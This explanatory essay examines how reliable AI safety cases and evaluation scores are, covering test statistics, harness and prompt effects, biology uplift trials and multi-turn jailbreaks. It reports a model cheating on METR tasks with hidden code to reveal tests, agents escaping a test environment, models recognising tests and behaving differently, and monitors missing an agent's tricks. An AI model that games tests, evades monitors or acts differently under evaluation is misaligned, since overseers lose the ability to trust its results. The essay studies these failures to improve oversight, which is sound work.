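The usual reply to Leveson is that someone else should attack the argument. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson, who worked on Britain's offshore regime at the Health and Safety Executive, accepts her point about bias. He says it is why British and Australian offshore regulators challenge each case rigorously, and he complains that she says too little about them.

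Independent scrutiny did not save XV230, though, because the people who should have questioned the Nimrod safety case missed its errors. Haddon-Cave notes a similar weakness described at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Tim Kelly, who helped develop GSN, points out that criticising a safety case takes different skills from writing one, and that organisations often overlook the skills needed to criticise.

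Some methods make finding fault a separate task. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) does this through a search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. A team can also write a counter-case, which argues that the system is dangerous. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) presents one for a Google DeepMind model. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid suggested changing the top claim from "the system is safe" to "the risks are controlled" and listing where they are not, so that an author can report a problem without abandoning the conclusion.

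These are good remedies if people outside the original team apply them. A developer's staff can list many minor defeaters and miss the serious one, for the same reason they missed it when they wrote the case.

It is hard to tell how much damage confirmation bias does in practice. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers wrote that assessors work the same way whether or not the rules require a safety case, and that he saw no systematic bias, but this is only one person's impression. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research safety cases, reject some objections to them but call the risk of confirmation bias credible.

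Accident figures also do not show whether safety cases reduce accidents. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gives no source and that North Sea data do not support her claim. But the data he cites start in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime began there, so they cannot show whether the regime made accidents more or less common. As he says, major accidents are rare, and it is difficult to prove that a safety case prevented one.

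### The rule of three

A perfectly unbiased author would still have trouble with the evidence from tests. Suppose a model passes all *n* trials in a test. If its probability of failing on any one trial is *p*, and the trials are independent, the probability of a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, the testers find the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

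(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *n* × *p* is about 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the 5% figure in the invented case of model M, which tried to write attack code for 60 flaws and never succeeded. After 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1%. That is still too few trials to distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails slightly less than once in a hundred tries.

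A failure rate that sounds low can mean many failures for a popular product. Take an invented service that answers 100 million requests a day:

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |

If the model fails once in the test, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*. The developer can correct the fault, but the result is a different model, so strictly the count of clean trials restarts at zero.

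Buhl and colleagues' sketch uses a yearly limit of one in ten million for the chance of a catastrophe. A developer with only a clean record as evidence would need about 30 million years of operation to support that limit.

Software engineers have known about this problem since at least 1993, when Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined aircraft software that must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take one computer about 340,000 years of testing. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini pointed out the same year that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing is only about one half. Engineers usually know more than this, such as how carefully its programmers worked and how similar programs have performed. Littlewood and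 Strigini concluded that such evidence could not make up for so large a shortfall in testing.

Bloomfield and Rushby's warning about weak techniques applies more strongly to AI, because tests of AI models rarely meet even the conditions the calculation requires.

Testers often write a few scenarios and then vary the wording. If 300 trials consist of ten scenarios with 30 wordings each, and the model always responds the same way to every wording of a scenario, the testers have only ten independent results. The upper bound is then about 26%, not 1%. Real results usually lie between these extremes, and a reviewer cannot tell where from the number of trials alone.

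**Sampling.** The trials must also be a random sample of the situations the model will face in use. Developers do not know what those will be, because customers find new uses for the model and connect it to new tools after release. Attackers choose their requests deliberately, so if one request in a million gets past the safeguards, an attacker who finds it can send it again and share it. If the model can detect that it is being tested, its behaviour in the test may not predict its behaviour elsewhere.

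Joshua Clymer, who led the work that sorted safety arguments into four categories, worries about faults that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. A model that does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks would have a 74% chance of completing 3,000 independent trials without doing it, but would do it about 1,000 times in ten million tasks. If all copies of the model share the fault, those 1,000 incidents may also happen close together.

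### How far better testing can help

One defence of testing is that the rule of three assumes failures are random, which is wrong for some claims. If a model cannot do arithmetic, it will fail nearly every problem that needs arithmetic, and a few dozen varied problems are enough to establish this. A modest number of tests can therefore support an inability argument, provided that the developer elicits the ability properly and the harm requires it. The rule is a much greater obstacle to claims about behaviour, such as "the model will not deceive its users", because a single exception may matter.

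Testers can also search where failures are most likely. If skilled attackers spend a month on a model's weakest points and find no failures, that is better evidence than 300 ordinary requests. But converting that result into a failure rate requires an assumption about how these attackers compare with future ones.

A more ambitious answer is to use layers of protection. Suppose a developer shows that an AI agent attempts a forbidden action in at most one task in 1,000, and that a monitor misses at most one attempt in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one in a million, and showing each rate requires only about 3,000 trials without a failure.

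The multiplication is valid only if the monitor is as reliable on the agent's real attempts as it was on the attempts in the test. If the developer built both from the same model, the monitor may miss exactly the tricks the agent uses. If it misses half of them, the combined rate is one in 2,000. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to running several versions of a program side by side. They argued that engineers could not assume the versions would fail independently, and that checking this would take as much testing as the original problem, because engineers would have to observe how often all the versions failed together.

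### When the form is more convincing than the content

A poor safety case can look thorough. Haddon-Cave has seen GSN diagrams several yards long, and warns that complexity can give false comfort. Kelly says that complex, coloured diagrams with hyperlinks can dazzle both their makers and their readers. A board member looking at 200 neatly connected boxes may feel more confident than one reading two pages on how little anyone knows, even if the evidence is the same. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases for AI, acknowledge the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance because they are so hard to write and review well.

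Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will reason worse about it, and that they should collect and report evidence of risk instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that he is describing what engineers call "paper safety", and that developers who start their safety case at the design stage should be collecting that evidence anyway. This answers Greenblatt's criticism only if developers do start that early, rather than when the model is ready for release.

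Greenblatt also expects safety cases to have little effect on what companies do, especially the less responsible ones. He doubts that a company would slow down on its own if it found that it could not make a strong case. Suppose one developer spends months on a safety case and publishes it with 12 unresolved defeaters, while a rival publishes a page of good scores. The careful developer has spent more, released later and given journalists 12 problems to ask about, so its rival may look safer.

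Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood, thinks that safety researchers generally spend too much effort on situations with enough political will for burdensome precautions. Clymer himself thinks that safety cases are valuable mainly because they help researchers think more clearly, and that for now policy should ask companies to report the risks they observe. Such reports require fewer resources than a safety case, and a company can publish one even when it cannot show that its model is safe.

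Supporters answer that the unequal burden is a reason to make safety cases compulsory. The developer wants to release the system and knows most about it, so it should have to justify the release. They also think this duty would stay useful longer than detailed rules, because developers could change their methods as the technology changed. But Buhl and colleagues concede that rules are cheaper to follow and easier to enforce, and that governments would need a body able to review the cases.

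Without capable reviewers, compulsion may only produce more paper. The Nimrod's safety case was itself compulsory, under regulations from 2002.

There is some evidence that even compulsory safety cases improve people's thinking. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 study by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's offshore rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. Opinions on safety culture were more mixed, and some companies questioned the cost. The study reviewed perceived benefits, so it cannot show that the rules prevented accidents. It does suggest that writing a safety case can be useful to its author even when the case proves little to an outsider.

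### What else sceptics would accept

Sceptics want evidence that depends less on what the developer chooses to show. Few of them want developers to stop testing or writing down their reasoning.

In a message to the safety engineers' mailing list in February 2014, Leveson argued that a process prescribed by the regulator is not open to confirmation bias, because the applicant doesn't select the information for the regulator. An AI regulator could, for example, specify the tests and the hours of elicitation, and require developers to report every result, good or bad. This would stop a developer from leaving out unfavourable runs, but people could still carry out the steps carelessly or explain away the results. Wilkinson adds that prescriptive rules also rest on an unproven assumption, that whoever follows them will be safe. Aviation has decades of accidents to learn from, whereas nobody yet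 knows which way of training a model reliably makes it safe.

Developers can also build limits into the system. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson shares the York researchers' complaint about timing and adds that safety work focuses on compliance instead of building safety into the system. A real fire suppression system might have saved XV230 regardless of what was in the safety case. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be a payment account with a low spending limit enforced by the bank, or a machine with no network connection. A reviewer can check such limits by inspecting the system, and they hold even if the model misbehaves in a way no test revealed. But they make the product less useful, and limits that exist only in software can have faults, as OpenAI learned when its agents got out of a test environment in July 2026.

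The remaining source is monitoring in use, which provides the only sample certain to come from real conditions. Suppose a developer claims that its model gives a certain kind of harmful answer at most once in 100,000 conversations, and monitors find five such answers in the first 100,000. If the claim were true and the failures independent, the chance of finding at least five would be less than 0.4%. The developer should then withdraw the claim, and it needs a rule, set in advance, that requires this, as well as someone responsible for making the comparison. The RAF had years of records of fuel leaks, which contradicted the safety case from the day it was finished.

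Monitoring counts failures only after they happen, and only those the monitors can detect. That may be tolerable for a rude or mistaken answer, but for a catastrophe the developer has to watch for earlier signs, such as attempts that a safeguard blocked, and decide beforehand how many would be enough to withdraw the model.

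## Does a result hold when the test set-up or the model changes?

Until a developer has records from real use, reviewers have to rely on test scores, and a score can change by several points even when the model hasn't changed. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran the same published tests on the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B. Their results on a set of school maths problems differed by more than five percentage points, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

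The institutes shared their code and read the transcripts together until they found the cause. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had allowed the model different amounts of text to reason in. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American institute's 96.4% and the British institute's 94.8%. Anyone who saw only Singapore's first figure would have thought the model got one problem in ten wrong, rather than about one in 25.

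They could trace the fault because each had the others' code and logs. A reader of a model report has only one score and a description of the set-up, and has to judge which details of the set-up could have changed the score.

### Answer format

The answer format affected whether OpenAI's o3 appeared to improve on its predecessor, o1, in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, where a model must find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. When OpenAI released o3, it reported that both models had scored 59% when choosing one answer per question. SecureBio later tested both in its recommended format, which requires models to pick out every correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44% in that format.

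When a question has one answer to choose, a model can succeed by recognising a single true statement and ignoring the rest. In the harder format, it has to judge every statement. If each question lists five statements and the model judges each one independently, a score of 35% means it judges about 81% of statements correctly, and a score of 44% means about 85%. So the harder format can reveal a gain that the easier one hides, but it also makes a modest gain look large. Neither the score nor the share of statements judged correctly directly measures the model's skill in virology.

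Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been saturated, meaning that better models no longer scored higher on it. NTI warns that test results support comparisons between model generations only while the tasks are unsaturated. The format may not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI had used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

The o3 report named the format, so a specialist could have been suspicious. Other readers needed an explanation such as "this version may be too easy to separate our two latest models". OpenAI gave that kind of explanation for another test in the same report, which it had changed from multiple choice to open answers.

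### Prompts

The three institutes also gave Llama a reading test that includes questions with no answer. The UK institute used plain instructions, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore's institute added four worked examples, and the model scored 77.5. The US institute told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining more prescriptive instructions, and the model scored 82.7. The model's abilities were the same throughout, but it may guess at unanswerable questions if the instructions don't say how to treat them.

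More elaborate prompts can also lower a model's score. In 2025 the same network of institutes published a third joint exercise, this time on AI agents. British, European and Australian teams ran two anonymous open models, E and F, on two sets of hacking tasks, Intercode and Cybench. The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), compares Intercode results across prompts. Model E's average success rate fell from 67.5% with the ordinary prompt to 62.0% with one that asked for reasoning and 62.8% with one that included a worked example. Model F's rate fell from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8% respectively. A tester who used the worked-example prompt, assuming it would help, would have understated both models' success rates.

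### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, scores models on how few actions they need compared with people. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8%. The low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished commercial video games.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes Sol's low initial score to the test harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI then kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material, as it does in its own products. On the public games, Sol's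 score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced about a sixth as much output.

This is the developer's own account, but ARC Prize found an even larger effect when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets them carry forward only the notes they choose to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the company designed for its model. These are some of the scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

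| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The published comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses the best score in each column, so the two scores also differ in reasoning effort. When effort is the same, the gap is 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high". The table also shows that two settings can interact. Effort hardly changes the score with the Adapter, but it changes the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness, where "low" does worse than "none".

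OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed Astra's score of 99.9% in a table beside Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used the company's own harness, with two changed settings. A careful reader could have guessed that Sol had not, but could not have known how much this affected the scores. Journalists missed the difference too, and TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had published the comparison without mentioning the harness. OpenAI could have made the effect clear by adding one line stating that Astra scored 62.7% on the harness that gave Sol 7.8%, which would still have been a very large improvement.

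OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which harness to use. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI's July results that its official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI recommends the settings that customers use. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, which is sensible because they measure different things. The higher score is usually more relevant for judging danger, because an attacker has no reason to use a harness that makes the model lose track of its work.

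Sol's first score is also an example of weak elicitation. The 13.3% reflected a fault in the harness, so it was not evidence that Sol could not learn an unfamiliar environment. OpenAI found the fault because it did not believe a disappointing score. When a low score is good news, as in a test of bioweapons skills, confirmation bias makes developers less likely to look for such faults, so reviewers should ask how hard the developer looked.

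### Attempts and computing power

Extra attempts raise a score when a model succeeds only some of the time. On Intercode, Model F had both successful and failed attempts on 57% of the tasks, and Model E had both on 49%. Whether a model can do such a task depends on how many attempts it gets.

The earlier calculations, in which several attempts turned a low success rate into a high one, assumed that all tasks were equally hard and all attempts independent, but real tests can be very different. SRE-Bench asks models to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. Under the earlier assumptions, four attempts would have given 96%, so Sol must have failed many of the same tasks repeatedly. Astra scored 88.0% and 99.2% on the same two measures. Readers cannot work out one figure from the other,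 so developers should publish both.

Whether a higher limit on tokens (the units of text that models read and write) improves results depends on the model. It can help by letting a model notice and correct mistakes. But when testers doubled Model E's limit on Cybench from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, it solved almost nothing more, even though it had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failures at the lower limit. It had been using its tokens unproductively, and in 28.9% of the runs checked on Intercode it repeated an identical action at least three times in a row. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, warns that a stronger model might use the extra tokens well, and that a low limit would then lead testers to underestimate it.

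### The scoring rule

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks take people from a few minutes to about a day. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in the same kind of harness. Sol exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task forbade. In one case, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that would reveal the tests its final answer had to pass.

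METR (2026) then calculated the time horizon under different rules:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The estimate depends on the task length at which success turns into failure. If cheating counts as failure, that point falls within the range of task lengths tested. If it counts as success, Sol fails so rarely that the estimate is far longer than the longest task. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

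Each rule relies on an assumption about how Sol would have done without cheating, which METR could not observe. Counting cheating as failure assumes Sol would have failed those tasks, counting it as success assumes Sol would have solved them, and leaving the tasks out assumes they were no harder for Sol than others of the same length. But a model may well cheat most on the tasks it cannot solve. For an inability argument, a cautious reviewer would treat 11.3 hours as a low estimate. Even that figure could be too high, because any cheating METR failed to detect counted as success.

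METR's post gave all three figures and called none of them robust, so its readers could see the problem. Someone who saw only the first figure, 11.3 hours, for example on a chart, would miss it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that this figure would put Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A chart could make the problem clear with the note "Counting cheating as success raises this above 270 hours."

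METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. That may be reasonable, but METR's own measurement, the one most independent of OpenAI, did little to support the conclusion.

Graders apply scoring rules differently too. Two AI models and human annotators judged whether agents had behaved safely in the third joint exercise's tests on fraud and leaks of private data. One model disagreed with the annotators in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. The AI graders were more lenient in most languages, so a report that used them alone would have made the agents look safer.

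### Safeguards on and off

A score with the safeguards off measures what the model can do, while a score from the released product also depends on how well its safeguards work.

OpenAI tested Astra without its production safeguards on ExploitBench, where models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. The public version refuses to write even a proof-of-concept attack. If a regulator ran ExploitBench on that version, the score might be close to zero. The regulator would learn that the refusals work on plain requests, but not how well the model can write attacks without them. A company that bought Astra to test its own defences because of the 100% score would find that the public version refuses to write the attacks.

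Safeguards also affect comparisons of behaviour. On an internal OpenAI test of how safely models use a computer, where lower is better, Sol scored 22.0% and Astra 2.4%. With AutoReview, an extra check on what an agent is about to do, they scored 4.3% and 1.8%. The scores without AutoReview support the claim that Astra itself behaves much better than Sol. For a customer using AutoReview, the improvement is 2.5 percentage points. OpenAI published both pairs of scores, so readers can use the pair that fits their question.

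METR does not say in its post on Sol which version of the model produced the time horizons. OpenAI had given it the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual safeguards. The two may perform similarly on ordinary programming tasks, but readers have no way to tell.

### Which model took the test

Even a correct model name can refer to several systems. OpenAI states in footnotes that its scores come from its research environment or its programming interface, and that ChatGPT may respond slightly differently because its system prompt and tools are different. The version of Sol in OpenAI's table also differs slightly from the one people use in ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

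Other companies may host the same model and change it to save money, for example by storing its weights less precisely (quantisation) or shortening the text it can take in. Faults in their software can also make the model perform worse. The International Network advises evaluators to run a few questions first, compare the result with the developer's published scores or other evaluations, and investigate any large gap. This check detects a degraded model if the published score is sound. It would not have revealed the harness problem on ARC-AGI-3 to an evaluator who used the same harness as everyone else.

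Small differences between versions of one release rarely overturn a conclusion. Using the same evidence for a successor model is much riskier, because further training can add abilities that earlier tests did not cover.

### How much the harness usually matters

The 37-point gap between Astra's two best scores is unusual but not unique. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of programming tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. It also cites a public leaderboard on which a single model's score moved by nearly 48 points. These differences are larger than the gains of two to four points that papers often present as progress in the models.

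Other studies find that the harness has a much smaller effect. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models through 642 programming tasks in three harnesses. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared results across many benchmarks and found that the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness.

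The harness can still matter despite these small percentages, because when each outcome is a plain success or failure, even an important difference explains little of the variation. If two harnesses succeed 45% and 55% of the time, the choice between them explains just 1% of the variation. By the same arithmetic, with success rates near one half, 0.3% corresponds to two harnesses about five percentage points apart, and 2.7% to two models about 16 points apart. In the Harbor study, the best and worst harnesses were nearly nine points apart, which is less than the difference between a strong model and a weak one but more than the difference between many competing models.

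The harnesses in the programming study were also all competent. Each let the model run commands, two added tools for reading and editing files, and none discarded the model's reasoning after every step. Swapping one competent harness for another probably doesn't change the result much, but using a harness that leaves out something the model depends on can ruin the result.

Averages can also hide a bad match between a model and a harness. One of the three models, Inkling, did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in a harness called Pi than in the other two. *MedicalHarness* (2026) proposes measuring this by running every model in every harness several times, then dividing the variation in scores into the parts due to the model, the harness, particular pairings of the two, and noise between repeated runs. Without the repeated runs, testers may mistake noise for an effect of the harness. *The Double Measurement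 Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four harnesses on 15 customer-service tasks, and found that scores could vary about as much from one run to the next as they did between harnesses.

Public leaderboards rarely allow this kind of analysis. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that most harnesses appeared with only one benchmark, so it is hard to tell how much of a score is due to the model, the harness or the benchmark. It concluded that rankings of the models alone are less reliable than they look.

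Safety scores also depend on the set-up. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models and found that harnesses changed scores by different amounts on different safety benchmarks. These differences explained 1.5% of the variation in scores, nearly as much as the 1.9% explained by models doing well or badly on different benchmarks. One cause was that a harness could keep a safety instruction written for multiple-choice questions but then ask the model for something else.

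In the third joint exercise, most of the settings that the institutes varied had little effect, and the choice of benchmark mattered most. This is only partly reassuring, because both models were weak. They solved about one Cybench task in ten, and changing the prompt can do little for a model that cannot do the task. The exercise also shows that a summary can misstate a finding. According to the full report, Model E got worse at higher temperatures and Model F was less sensitive, but AISI's summary swaps the two, so a tester who relied on it would adjust the wrong model.

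### What makes a result stable

Testers cannot try every combination of settings, but they can report the range of scores they get. After comparing their reading tests, the first three institutes found that the spread of scores across prompting strategies described Llama better than any single score. Reviewers need to know whether the conclusion changes anywhere in that range. Suppose a developer will add safeguards to any model that scores at least 50% on a hacking test. If reasonable set-ups give scores between 22% and 38%, the decision is the same whichever score is right. If they give scores between 44% and 61%, the decision depends on the set-up, and the developer should not present 44% as its result.

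Ablations, in which testers change or remove one part of the set-up at a time, show what a score depends on. Removing a part works only if the models can no longer use it. In the joint exercise, the testers took away the agents' tool for running Python programs but left Python installed. Both models started it through another tool, and Model F used 120 times as many tokens on Intercode as a result. The success rate fell only a little, but this is weak evidence about whether the models need Python, because they could still use it.

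Changing one setting at a time can also miss interactions. Someone who varied Astra's reasoning effort only in the Provider Adapter would have concluded that effort doesn't matter. Evaluators should therefore try combinations of the settings most likely to affect each other, such as effort and harness. AISI suggests quick trials on a few representative tasks to find good settings for each model before the full test. Evaluators can then spend most of their budget on the settings that made a difference.

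An inability argument depends on the highest score anyone could get from the model. Testers try to approach that score by turning the safeguards off and combining the best prompts, harness and budget they can find. Their result is only a lower bound, because someone else may do better. They are probably near the limit if the score stops rising as they add attempts and tokens, and if a second team using different methods cannot beat it.

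Testers should also rule out faults in the test environment before they attribute a failure to the model. In the joint exercise, the agents ran into faults in the virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. In the programming study, two of the harnesses supplied a different version of a software component from the one the grader used, and the grader crashed on 13 runs.

A high score needs much less of this work, provided it is legitimate. If a model reliably writes working attacks in one set-up, that is enough to show it can write them, even if it fails in many others.

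## Does a result hold outside the test?

A score can stay the same in every reasonable set-up and still be a poor guide to what happens when people use the model. The test task may differ from the one that matters, or the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The developer may also be wrong about the conditions the test ran under.

### Biology tests and a real laboratory

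In the comparison by Reed and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat human experts on three of six biology tests. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied novices attempting real laboratory work in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could search the web, and one could also use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The models that novices used included the Gemini 2.5 models, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.

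The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff told participants the goals but gave them no instructions, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the web (6.6%).

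The models may still have helped with parts of the work. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in their favour about 6% of the time. The researchers also tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks. They estimated that model help multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a moderate reduction in that chance to more than a doubling. The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about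 a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing.

Whether the trial is reassuring depends on the claim. STREAM's sample entry treated a gain of 30 percentage points in novices' success rate as one sign of danger. For the core tasks, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' completion rates has an upper end of 2.62. Even that ratio would raise completion from 6.6% to only about 17%, a gain of 11 points. The trial is therefore good evidence that these models fell short of the threshold, but it cannot rule out that they doubled the success rate.

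Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may overstate how much a model helps a novice. Experts write the questions in tests such as SecureBio's virology test, using technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the sequences and materials the models suggested were often wrong, and people who used the models requested the right materials at about the same rate as people who didn't. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, perhaps because handling cells is easier to show than to explain. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more practice with the models might not have helped.

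The benchmark may be a better guide than the trial if the threat model involves a trained biologist, who can ask precise questions and reject bad answers. The trial recruited only novices.

The trial is also a proxy for a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did the tasks separately, which spared them much of an attacker's work. But they had only eight weeks, could not study at home, and used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. A developer that cited the trial for a late-2026 model would be making a substitution, in CAE terms. The side warrant would be that the new model helps novices no more than the old ones did, and the trial does not support that.

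### Refusal rates and long conversations

Tests of harmful behaviour use proxies too. A common one is how often a model refuses harmful requests that testers send one at a time. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model did better on a set of tests someone built.

Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes two examples from Anthropic. In the first, a model that refuses every question about suicide could score well on refusals, although a person in crisis may need a sympathetic reply and directions to human help. In the second, a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each message may look harmless, but the whole conversation shows that the user wants to run a romance scam.

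Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and adapt to the tested model's replies. It also recommends failing the tested model if any reply is inappropriate. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's reason: "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth."

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) of Cisco, a technology company that sells security products, attacked the same models with single prompts and over whole conversations. They report that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time with single prompts and 24.68% of the time in conversations. For the Claude models, the rates rose from 2.19–3.64% to 11.16–16.20%. A buyer who saw only the single-prompt rates would have thought GPT-5.4 about as resistant as the Claude models.

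Some of this rise may come from more attempts. If each message had an independent 2.74% chance of success, ten messages would produce at least one success 24% of the time, even without gradual persuasion. Researchers can separate the two effects by measuring how often the model's replies are safe at each point in a conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) did this and reported that safety got worse over long conversations, apparently not because the attacker's messages became more harmful or effective. It also notes that the European Union's code of practice requires evaluations but does not explicitly address the limits of single-prompt tests.

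A safety score can measure something narrower than its name suggests. On 1 December 2026 the firm Artificial Analysis launched a "Safety Index", which measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so a model could not score well by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' announcement, *Toward a safer future* (2026), mentions recent incidents in which models pursued their goals with harmful side effects. But a model can cause such harm during a task it should accept, so an index based on refusals may miss it. Artificial Analysis calls the index a first step.

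### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a model behaves well only when a situation looks like a test, testers won't see its bad behaviour. In capability tests, the concern is sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance.

Most tests give a model questions or tasks without retraining it first. *When can we trust model evaluations?* points out that their results can be trusted only if the model is not gaming the tests. Running more such tests does not remove this problem.

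*Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an article in the magazine Transformer, reports that researchers examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos Preview during behavioural tests. In about 29% of transcripts, they found signs that the model suspected it was being tested, although it had written nothing about this in its reasoning. Reviewers who relied on the written reasoning would have missed those cases.

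A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. To check whether Mythos Preview did, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signals associated with recognising a test and repeated some of its tests. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, while the effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. The ordinary tests had therefore made the model look slightly better than it was on some measures. Anthropic had no direct evidence that this method would expose a model that misbehaved only when it believed a situation was real.

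Testers can also make their tests more realistic. UK AISI built software that imitates the environment AI agents work in, and ran real tasks through it. Models could not reliably tell these runs from records of actual use. They could still recognise some of the scenarios AISI had designed to test safety, perhaps because a clear opportunity to misbehave is unusual in ordinary work. AISI did not find any of three Claude models sabotaging research, but this result is less reassuring if the models recognised the scenarios as tests.

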